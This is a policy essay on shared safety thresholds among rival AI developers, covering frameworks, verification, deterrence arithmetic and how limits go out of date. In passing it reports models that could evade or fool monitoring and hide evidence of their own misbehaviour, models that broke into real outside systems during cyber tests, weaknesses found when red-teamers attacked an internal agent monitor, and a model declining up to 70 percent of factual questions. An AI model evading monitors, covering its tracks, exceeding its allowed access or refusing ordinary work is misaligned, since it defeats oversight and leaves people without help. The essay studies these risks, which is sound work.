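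Chinese researchers have arrived at a similar structure. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, developers must suspend its development, its release or both. Assessors set these lines by considering where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so most of it would be familiar to an American negotiator.

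The Shanghai laboratory's first tests also showed where agreement might fail. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. But most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, a danger that OpenAI had removed from its framework a few months earlier. The researchers also could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. American companies that adopted these lines would have had to restrict many products because of persuasion and manipulation, which some of them no longer tracked, and argue about the standard of proof for biological and chemical weapons. The framework also does not bind China's leading AI companies, so accepting it would not have helped Northgate predict what those companies would do.

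### Sharing only a few plain prohibitions

Developers and governments could avoid most of these disputes by limiting their agreement to acts that everyone rejects. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026.

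A plain prohibition is easier to agree on, as Schelling saw with "no gas", because nobody has to choose a baseline year or estimate how many novices a model would help. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon means much the same in Washington and Beijing, and neither side gives up anything it openly wants. Such a rule may also last longer than one based on a test score because it does not depend on how models work.

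The main objection to such prohibitions is that they leave out loss of control, the danger that worries many researchers most. They cover what people do with a model, or a model's most conspicuous actions. A model that secretly pursued its own aims might do nothing forbidden until nobody could stop it. A rule that no model may escape human control would be clear, but it might be too late to enforce by the time anyone could see a violation.

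Some proposals try to include this danger. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Applying this rule raises the earlier questions again. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and some of that code helps build the next Claude. Whether this is self-improvement with human approval is a matter of degree, because it depends on how carefully people review the code.

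A threshold for loss of control is also unusually hard to test. At the highest tier in OpenAI's regulatory document, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading control. A developer whose monitors found nothing would therefore learn little about whether its model had reached that tier. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by using a weaker condition. It recommends that developers make a safety argument as soon as it is plausible that their models could carry out seriously harmful sabotage. At first, developers may be able to argue simply that their models are not capable enough to do this.

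The first shared check in OpenAI's November proposal would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, though the company has not said what evidence would be enough. Such tests already exist in some form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers monitoring in ordinary conditions and when a model is trying to evade it. A common rule could require developers to stop training a model if its monitors miss more than an agreed share of planted violations. The cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, and a model might behave differently outside the test, but two developers could run the same test and compare the results.

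The objection is therefore a good reason to go beyond plain prohibitions, but not to delay them. Northgate and its rivals could accept a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons while still arguing about ninefold and 81-fold gains. But governments might then treat the subject as closed. A short list of prohibitions would be safer if it also required developers to stop when they could no longer show that they were able to monitor their models, with someone other than the developer judging the evidence.

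## Checking that rivals comply

An outsider can judge a developer's evidence only if that evidence is genuine and complete. Northgate might accept a common threshold, but it will hold back a model only if it can find out whether Calder is holding back too. Most of the activity it needs to know about happens inside Calder's offices and data centers.

### What a rival can see from outside

A common rule could require Calder to run certain tests, report the results, add safeguards, and stop or slow its training when a model crosses the threshold. If Calder has released the model, anyone can test whether it refuses dangerous requests. A large training run needs a large data center, which is hard to hide. But the same chips can also serve customers, so the data center's existence doesn't show that Calder is training a model.

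Tests leave almost no evidence for outsiders to check. Calder can publish its good results and omit the bad ones, and nobody outside the company can tell how hard its testers tried. A slowdown is also hard to see, because release dates show only when a company chose to sell a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of the most useful facts METR learned about an unreleased Anthropic model was the date when most of the company's staff could start using it.

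A company can also be wrong about whether its own safeguards work. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the disclosure. During those months, an inspector who only asked Anthropic whether its filters worked would have received a sincere but wrong answer.

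### How good the checks have to be

A check can deter cheating without catching every breach. Suppose Calder gains 10 from a secret breach if nobody notices and loses 40 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *d*, Calder expects to gain 10(1 − *d*) − 40*d*, which is negative once *d* is above 20 percent. But a breach might be worth 100, for example if Calder expects the first company to automate AI research to stay ahead for good. The chance of detection must then exceed 100/140, or about 71 percent. For a 20 percent chance to be enough, the loss from being caught would have to exceed 400, which may be more than any court could collect, so the most dangerous thresholds need the most reliable checks.

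Checks also have to be quick. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company gets 3 per round if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 5. Suppose Northgate and Calder play many rounds, and each will race forever once it sees the other race. Let *w* be the weight Calder gives the next round relative to the present one. It is low if Calder is impatient or thinks the contest may end soon.

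Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*) to Calder. If Northgate detects cheating after one round, cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so Calder does at least as well by holding back when *w* is 0.5 or more. If Northgate takes two rounds to detect cheating, Calder gets the 5 twice, and *w* must be at least the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. If detection takes three rounds, *w* must be at least about 0.79.

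A round is roughly the time a company needs to gain a useful lead. Inspections every six months might be frequent enough if a new model takes a year to build, but if it takes two months, an inspection could come three rounds late. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to decide the race may also give the next round very little weight, so cooperation could become harder to sustain just as inspections fall behind.

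Six methods could supply the evidence:

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of a developer's documents | The developer's reasoning and the results it hands over | Results that the developer omits or doesn't know about | Little beyond the documents |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal decisions and the views of staff | Whatever lies outside the agreed access | Trade secrets, including ways to speed up research |
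| Cross-testing between companies | How a rival's model behaves | Models the rival has not shared | The testers' methods, and commercial plans if the model is unreleased |
| Protected reporting by staff | Deliberate breaches that employees know about | Mistakes that nobody has noticed | Secrets, and the person who reports them |
| Accounting for computing power | The number, location and use of chips | Dangerous abilities that need little computing power | The size and purpose of data centers |
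| Checks built into chips | Where a chip is and how much work it does | Chips without the feature | Customers' activity |

### Audits of the developer's own account

An outside assessment can depend heavily on the company being assessed. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research before the model's release. It relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, questionnaire answers, and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An assessment like this can expose faulty reasoning, but it would probably reveal a missing result only if the other numbers looked odd.

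Companies find it harder to omit information when they are asked specific questions. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. It is also easier to penalize a company for answering a direct question falsely than for leaving something out of a report.

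In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

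Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but the review was published without redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. They had seen examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that had read only the public report would therefore have overestimated that monitoring.

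Document reviews can also lead a company to correct its claims. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can look for things a developer would not think to report. Amodei compares them to government supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model as it is trained, follow the decisions about its development and talk directly to staff.

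METR's team began this kind of work at Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up the power to veto their conclusions, though it can still require them to redact sensitive information.

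Their first big question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding it up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, with a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

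Between August 12 and October 29, METR also studied benchmark scores for unreleased models and measurements from training, and it interviewed researchers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that by October, AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase in speed.

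METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rival would want this sort of information and could not have obtained it from outside. Still, access doesn't settle every dispute. If a common rule set the limit at twice the normal pace, and the plausible range were 1.3 to 3 times, Northgate and Calder could disagree about whether the limit had been crossed, even if both trusted the evaluator completely.

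Rivals would have to trust METR's report a good deal, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its report and describe in general terms what was missing. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

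This conflict is especially severe for rules about the pace of research. The records that would convince Northgate that Calder is keeping to a speed limit may also show Northgate how to work faster. A single evaluator with access to both companies could reduce the problem by reporting only whether each has complied. METR has already assessed several rivals at once. In a pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026, it examined the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might run outside human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes any further redactions that were important to its conclusions. Assessments like this could eventually supply the strong evidence about competitors that Anthropic's competitor-dependent commitments require.

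An evaluator that holds several rivals' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and that in a later incident attackers had probed its public-facing systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case.

OpenAI's first embedded assessments have a narrower scope. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect any attempt to do so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns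 from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI will cover only the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Evaluators checking compliance with a shared threshold need broader access, because seeing one training run does not let them confirm that a company has stopped all the others.

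Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. This would suit a common rule well, because five developers could all make the same claims and their evaluators could give comparable answers.

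A harsher criticism is that the evaluators are too weak to restrain anyone. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies for its work but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges adds that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, unlike a bank, which cannot expel its government supervisor.

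METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it can criticize its host, but they don't address the point about power. A common rule could address it by treating the removal of an evaluator as a breach. Money is a related problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. If all five developers paid into one fund, an evaluator would have less reason to fear losing a client over a critical report.

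Outside scrutiny can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real outside system. While gathering records for METR in August, it realized the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity.

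### Letting rivals run the tests

Competitors have the expertise to test each other's models and a good reason to look hard for faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's already public models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated misuse, such as requests for help with terrorist attacks, while o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted some attempts to override their instructions very well but were weaker against other attacks, and that they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

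These results show that a rival can find problems and is willing to publish findings favorable to its competitor. But the exercise gave no evidence about unreleased models, which a shared threshold would most need to cover. Calder could also exaggerate a fault to delay Northgate's model, or the two could agree to test each other leniently. A common set of tests, with a neutral body checking the scoring, would make both problems less likely.

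Outsiders can test safeguards in a similar way. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. An audit that checked only whether the monitoring systems existed would have missed these weaknesses at both companies.

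### Staff who report a breach

A company that secretly breaks a rule has to hide the breach from its own staff or persuade them to keep quiet. Suppose 50 people at Calder know about a forbidden training run, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64 percent. That is more than enough to deter the breach worth 10, but it would not deter the one worth 100. If only ten people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. In practice, the chances are not independent, because colleagues may share the same loyalties or fear the same manager.

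California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law, but it protects only those whose job includes managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a data center might not qualify. Large developers must also give these protected employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Under a shared threshold, staff would also need protection when they reported a breach of the common rule. A regulator or joint auditor would need to receive the report, because sending it straight to a rival could reveal trade secrets.

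This method may weaken as AI takes over more of the work. If 50 researchers once had to know about a training run and AI systems can now do most of their jobs, a handful of executives might be enough to carry it out. Inspectors also can't rely on logs that the model under inspection can alter. METR has warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehavior, and it recommends protecting the tools that record what models do as carefully as other critical security systems.

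### Counting chips and checking their work

Computing power is the most physical part of AI development, so most plans for verification between countries start there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the work into several problems. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and establish that model test results are authentic.

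A large training run is conspicuous because of its scale. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a data center with 100,000 of them would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier developer. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 average American homes use. Inspectors could notice this, but they could not tell from electricity use alone whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

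*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of verification. Some are built into chips, some are outside them and some rely on people. Devices outside the chips could measure electricity use or the data traffic between chips. Training tends to require much more communication across a large group of chips than serving customers does, so measuring the traffic can help inspectors tell the two apart.

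Another method is to repeat part of the work. Calder would keep sealed records of what its chips had done, divided into short segments. An inspector would choose some segments at random, run them again and compare the results with the records. If 5 percent of the segments were false, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 64 percent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95 percent. The inspector would need access to Calder's code and data, so the repeat run might have to be done on a machine that both sides had examined and that showed only whether the results matched.

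Chips could also produce some of the evidence. A chip with a secret key could sign a record of how much work it had done, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that nobody had altered the record. A trusted server can put an upper limit on its distance from the chip by sending a message and timing the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light.

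All these methods measure computing power, so they are better suited to enforcing a halt or a speed limit than a capability threshold. They can't show that testers worked hard or that a filter blocks dangerous advice. Many of the devices still need to be built and tested against determined opponents.

Combining several methods can make up for the weakness of each. Six independent checks that each had a 20 percent chance of catching a breach would together catch it about 74 percent of the time, just enough to deter the breach worth 100. But they would also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged an honest developer 5 percent of the time, at least one of the six would do so about 26 percent of the time.

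### When the alarm is false

Even a fairly accurate check gives many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 1 party in 20 cheats, and a check flags 90 percent of cheats and 5 percent of honest parties. Among 1,000 parties, it would flag 45 of the 50 cheats and about 48 of the 950 honest ones, so about half of all alarms would be false.

A false alarm can start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Suppose a check wrongly flags Calder, and Northgate responds by resuming a training run it had paused. Calder knows it kept its word, so it sees Northgate's decision as the first breach and resumes its own training. The other three developers now see two real breaches and have to decide whether to follow. If five honest developers each face a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in every round, about 23 percent of rounds will have at least one. An agreement that collapsed at the first false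 alarm would last fewer than five rounds on average.

The obvious remedy is to investigate before retaliating. A second, independent check of the same accuracy, applied to everyone the first had flagged, would again flag about 41 of the 45 cheats but only two or three of the 48 honest parties. However, the two checks together would miss 19 percent of cheats instead of 10, and the second would take time. If it took a full round, the weight that Calder must give to the next round would rise from 0.5 to 0.71. An agreement could reduce the harm from the delay by requiring a flagged developer to suspend the disputed work during the investigation, while the others kept to their limits.

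### American rivals and Chinese ones

Northgate and Calder have the advantage of operating under the same government. A court can order either company to produce its records, a regulator can fine it, and an employee who reports a breach has some legal protection. An evaluator can work inside both companies without anyone suspecting it of spying for a foreign power. If an alarm is disputed, a judge or a shared auditor can examine the evidence.

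None of this is true of an American company and a Chinese one. Each government might treat the other's evaluators as spies, particularly in data centers that also do military work. Employees could face severe punishment for passing information to a foreign inspector. No court could fine both countries, and they might gain more from a breach than two companies would, because their security would be at stake. Detection would therefore have to be more reliable, although governments would probably let inspectors see less.

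Rivals might accept methods that reveal only a few facts, such as the number of chips in a data center and whether those chips are being used for a very large training run. But each side must trust the equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. China would be no more willing to rely on an American chip that reported its own activity, unless Chinese engineers could examine the design and control who received the reports. The United States would have the same concern about a Chinese chip.

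American companies could start by giving their existing evaluators more access, since the main obstacles are legal terms, money and trade secrets. For an agreement with China, engineers from both countries would first have to build and test much of the equipment. Governments that want the option of such an agreement would need to pay for that work before they know whether they will sign one.

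## How quickly thresholds go out of date

Governments could spend years building that equipment and agreeing on how to use it, and models will keep improving in the meantime. A threshold stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones if nearly every new model exceeds it, if models reach the maximum score on the test behind it, or if the quantity it is based on no longer tracks danger.

### Limits that too many models exceed

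When European negotiators agreed on the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, probably only one or two models had used that many. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30. The same year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the limit by the end of 2028.

California's limit of 10²⁶ is the figure President Joe Biden used in an October 2023 executive order. The first model to pass it was probably xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, almost a year before the law took effect. Kumar and Manning expected 45 to 148 models above the limit by the end of 2028. Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count today, because most developers don't publish how much computing power they use.

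Suppose a regulator can examine ten models thoroughly in a year. If two models exceed the limit, it can examine both, but if 100 do, it can examine only one in ten, and the limit no longer helps it choose which ones. California partly avoids this problem because its strictest duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

### Tests that reach their maximum score

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose quickly and then levelled off. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score higher without cheating.

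Some tests of dangerous capabilities have stopped being useful in the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. A survey has no maximum score, but Calder would probably not accept the opinions of 16 Northgate employees as proof that their company had stayed below a common threshold.

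METR's best-known measure has no maximum score either. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To do this, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of about 12 hours came with a range of 5 to 66. A METR researcher told Lee that one task more or fewer could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above or below a shared threshold of 40 hours. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

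Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 and take four working weeks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The longest tasks took about 30 hours. Extending them to 160 hours would leave room for a little over a fivefold increase in the length of tasks models can complete. If that length doubled every four months, models would reach the new limit in less than ten months.

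*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest update, published on November 20. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Tasks like this may stay difficult for longer, but people have to score them, and Northgate's staff might score them differently from Calder's.

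### Measures that stop tracking danger

A computing power threshold goes out of date when developers can build better models without using more computing power. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A threshold set just above the amount used to train GPT-4.5 would not have covered GPT-5.

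Methods improve in the first stage of training too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, developers in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power they needed in 2019 for the same result. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations with 2019 methods would then need about 2.3 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the EU's limit. But Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so the gain for frontier models could be quite different.

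OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to compare models by pretraining loss, the logarithm of the perplexity measure described earlier. As a first step, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's figures on November 22. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported METR's analysis of them. It found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. If negotiators set a common limit 0.1 below the best model's loss, developers would reach it in about four and a half years at the old rate, but in less than eight months at the new one.

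The same measure would have missed a lot of progress before 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved over that period mostly through training after pretraining, especially training to reason. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

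The reason for the recent acceleration is uncertain. The figures cover only 13 models, which OpenAI tested on its own code. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI may just be catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Broader indexes of capability have not broken their earlier trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If gw is right, loss may soon fall more slowly again, and a limit designed for the current rate would then take effect later than its drafters intended.

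A limit can also make its own measure less informative if developers respond by improving models in ways it doesn't capture. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers facing a limit on pretraining would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

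### What happens while negotiators negotiate

METR found that the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America gives a more recent doubling time of four months. At that rate, task length would double 4.5 times during an 18-month negotiation, an increase of about 23-fold. A rule designed for models that could complete 16-hour tasks would first apply to models that could complete tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

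| Delay | Example | Growth in task length if it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 month | Average time between versions of Anthropic's policy, February to July 2026 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | A yearly review | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | Time before most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would start | 5.9 times | 23 times |
| 32 months | The EU's computing limit, from agreement to enforcement | 24 times | 256 times |

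A model that completes tasks 23 times as long is not necessarily 23 times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that models progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models also do worse on everyday work than on tests. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that the task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted, so the table may exaggerate how fast practical abilities change.

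Drafters could allow for the delay by writing the rule for the models they expect, but even specialists find it hard to predict progress. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A threshold can also be too high. If negotiators set it at 23 times today's level and the doubling time went back to seven months, models would take more than two and a half years to reach it.

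### The price of quick revisions

Anthropic can change its policy faster than a legislature can change a law. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, an average of 34 days apart. The July version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

Some of these revisions made the policy stricter. The April 29 version gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history. The May version redrew the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to match the danger more closely. But frequent changes make it harder to compare one year's promises with the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and new weapons. If the verdicts in the two reports differ, readers have to work out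 whether the model or the threshold changed. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up copies of most new versions of the policy.

Rivals have a bigger problem, because they need to know what Northgate will do next year. Suppose each revision has a 5 percent chance of seriously weakening Northgate's rule. After three revisions, the chance that the rule is still intact is about 86 percent. At Anthropic's fastest pace, Northgate would make 16 revisions in 18 months, and the chance would fall to about 44 percent. In the stag hunt described earlier, a rival holds back only if it is more than 50 percent confident that Northgate will too. The revisions could therefore restart the race even though each one was probably harmless.

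### Export controls on computers

The United States has many times revised the computing speed above which companies need a license to sell computers abroad. From January 1996, American companies needed a license to sell a computer to a military buyer in about 50 countries, including Russia and China, if it could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. The limit for civilian buyers was 7,000 million. Ordinary computers soon caught up. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement that showed its Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks, boasting that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon.

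The government raised the military limit to 6,500 million in 1999, to 12,500 million and then 28,000 million in 2000, to 85,000 million in January 2001, and to 190,000 million a year later, which was 95 times the 1996 limit. Without these increases, officials would have had to license machines that anyone could buy in a shop.

The measure also stopped reflecting how much computing power a buyer could obtain, because a buyer could link many small computers into a cluster more powerful than any machine it was allowed to import. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective, partly for this reason. The government adopted a different measure of performance in 2006 and has repeatedly raised the limit based on it as well.

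It is hard to say how much these increases updated the controls and how much they weakened them. Computer makers lobbied for higher limits because they wanted the sales, but they were right that the technology had spread. The auditors had already faulted the government in 1998 for relaxing the controls without enough evidence about what buyers could get elsewhere or how they might use the machines in weapons programs. Congress had tried to slow the increases in 1997 by requiring a 180-day wait before each one took effect. The wait gave critics time to object, but it also kept obsolete limits in force longer, and Congress cut it to 60 days in 2000.

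Companies can also design products to stay just under a precise limit. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set levels of both computing performance and communication speed. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that communicated more slowly, and the government took a year to tighten the rule. A developer could similarly stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations.

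### Ways to keep a threshold current

The simplest remedy is to review thresholds on fixed dates. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make those changes. A common rule also has to specify what happens if a review ends without agreement. Keeping the old threshold in force seems safer than letting it lapse, because a developer that dislikes the threshold could otherwise remove it just by blocking its renewal. The worst result of keeping it is probably that developers apply safeguards to some harmless models.

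A threshold could instead move with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected such a rule to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload manageable, while fixed limits would cover more new models each year. But suppose Heron used 10²⁶ operations and the largest run used 10²⁷. If Calder then trained a model with 10²⁸, the rule would no longer cover Heron, although its advice to a weapon maker would be as dangerous as before. Developers could loosen the rule for everyone by racing to train larger models. A relative threshold is therefore better for deciding which companies a regulator should watch than for deciding when a model needs safeguards.

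Legislators can also let a technical body update the numbers. The European Commission can already change the 10²⁵ limit without a new act of parliament. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds even the countries that voted against it. A body with similar power over AI thresholds could act within months, though developers would have a strong reason to influence its members.

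One protection against that influence is to make thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen. The body could tighten a threshold immediately, but to loosen one it would need the consent of most parties, a published justification and a waiting period. Loosening must still be possible, since the limits on computers would have become absurd if nobody could have raised them.

Pachocki's proposal partly avoids the need to predict how fast models will improve. As Kaplan describes it, developers would each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Faster progress would bring the next halt sooner but would not make it easier to resume. But the tests of monitoring would need regular revision, because a more capable model may find new ways to evade it.

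A limit on speed needs less revision than a limit on ability. Amodei proposes that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days. If Northgate took 120 days to build each model and waited 60 days before starting the next, it would produce about two models a year instead of three. If each model doubled the task length of the one before, task length would then grow eightfold during an 18-month negotiation instead of 23-fold.

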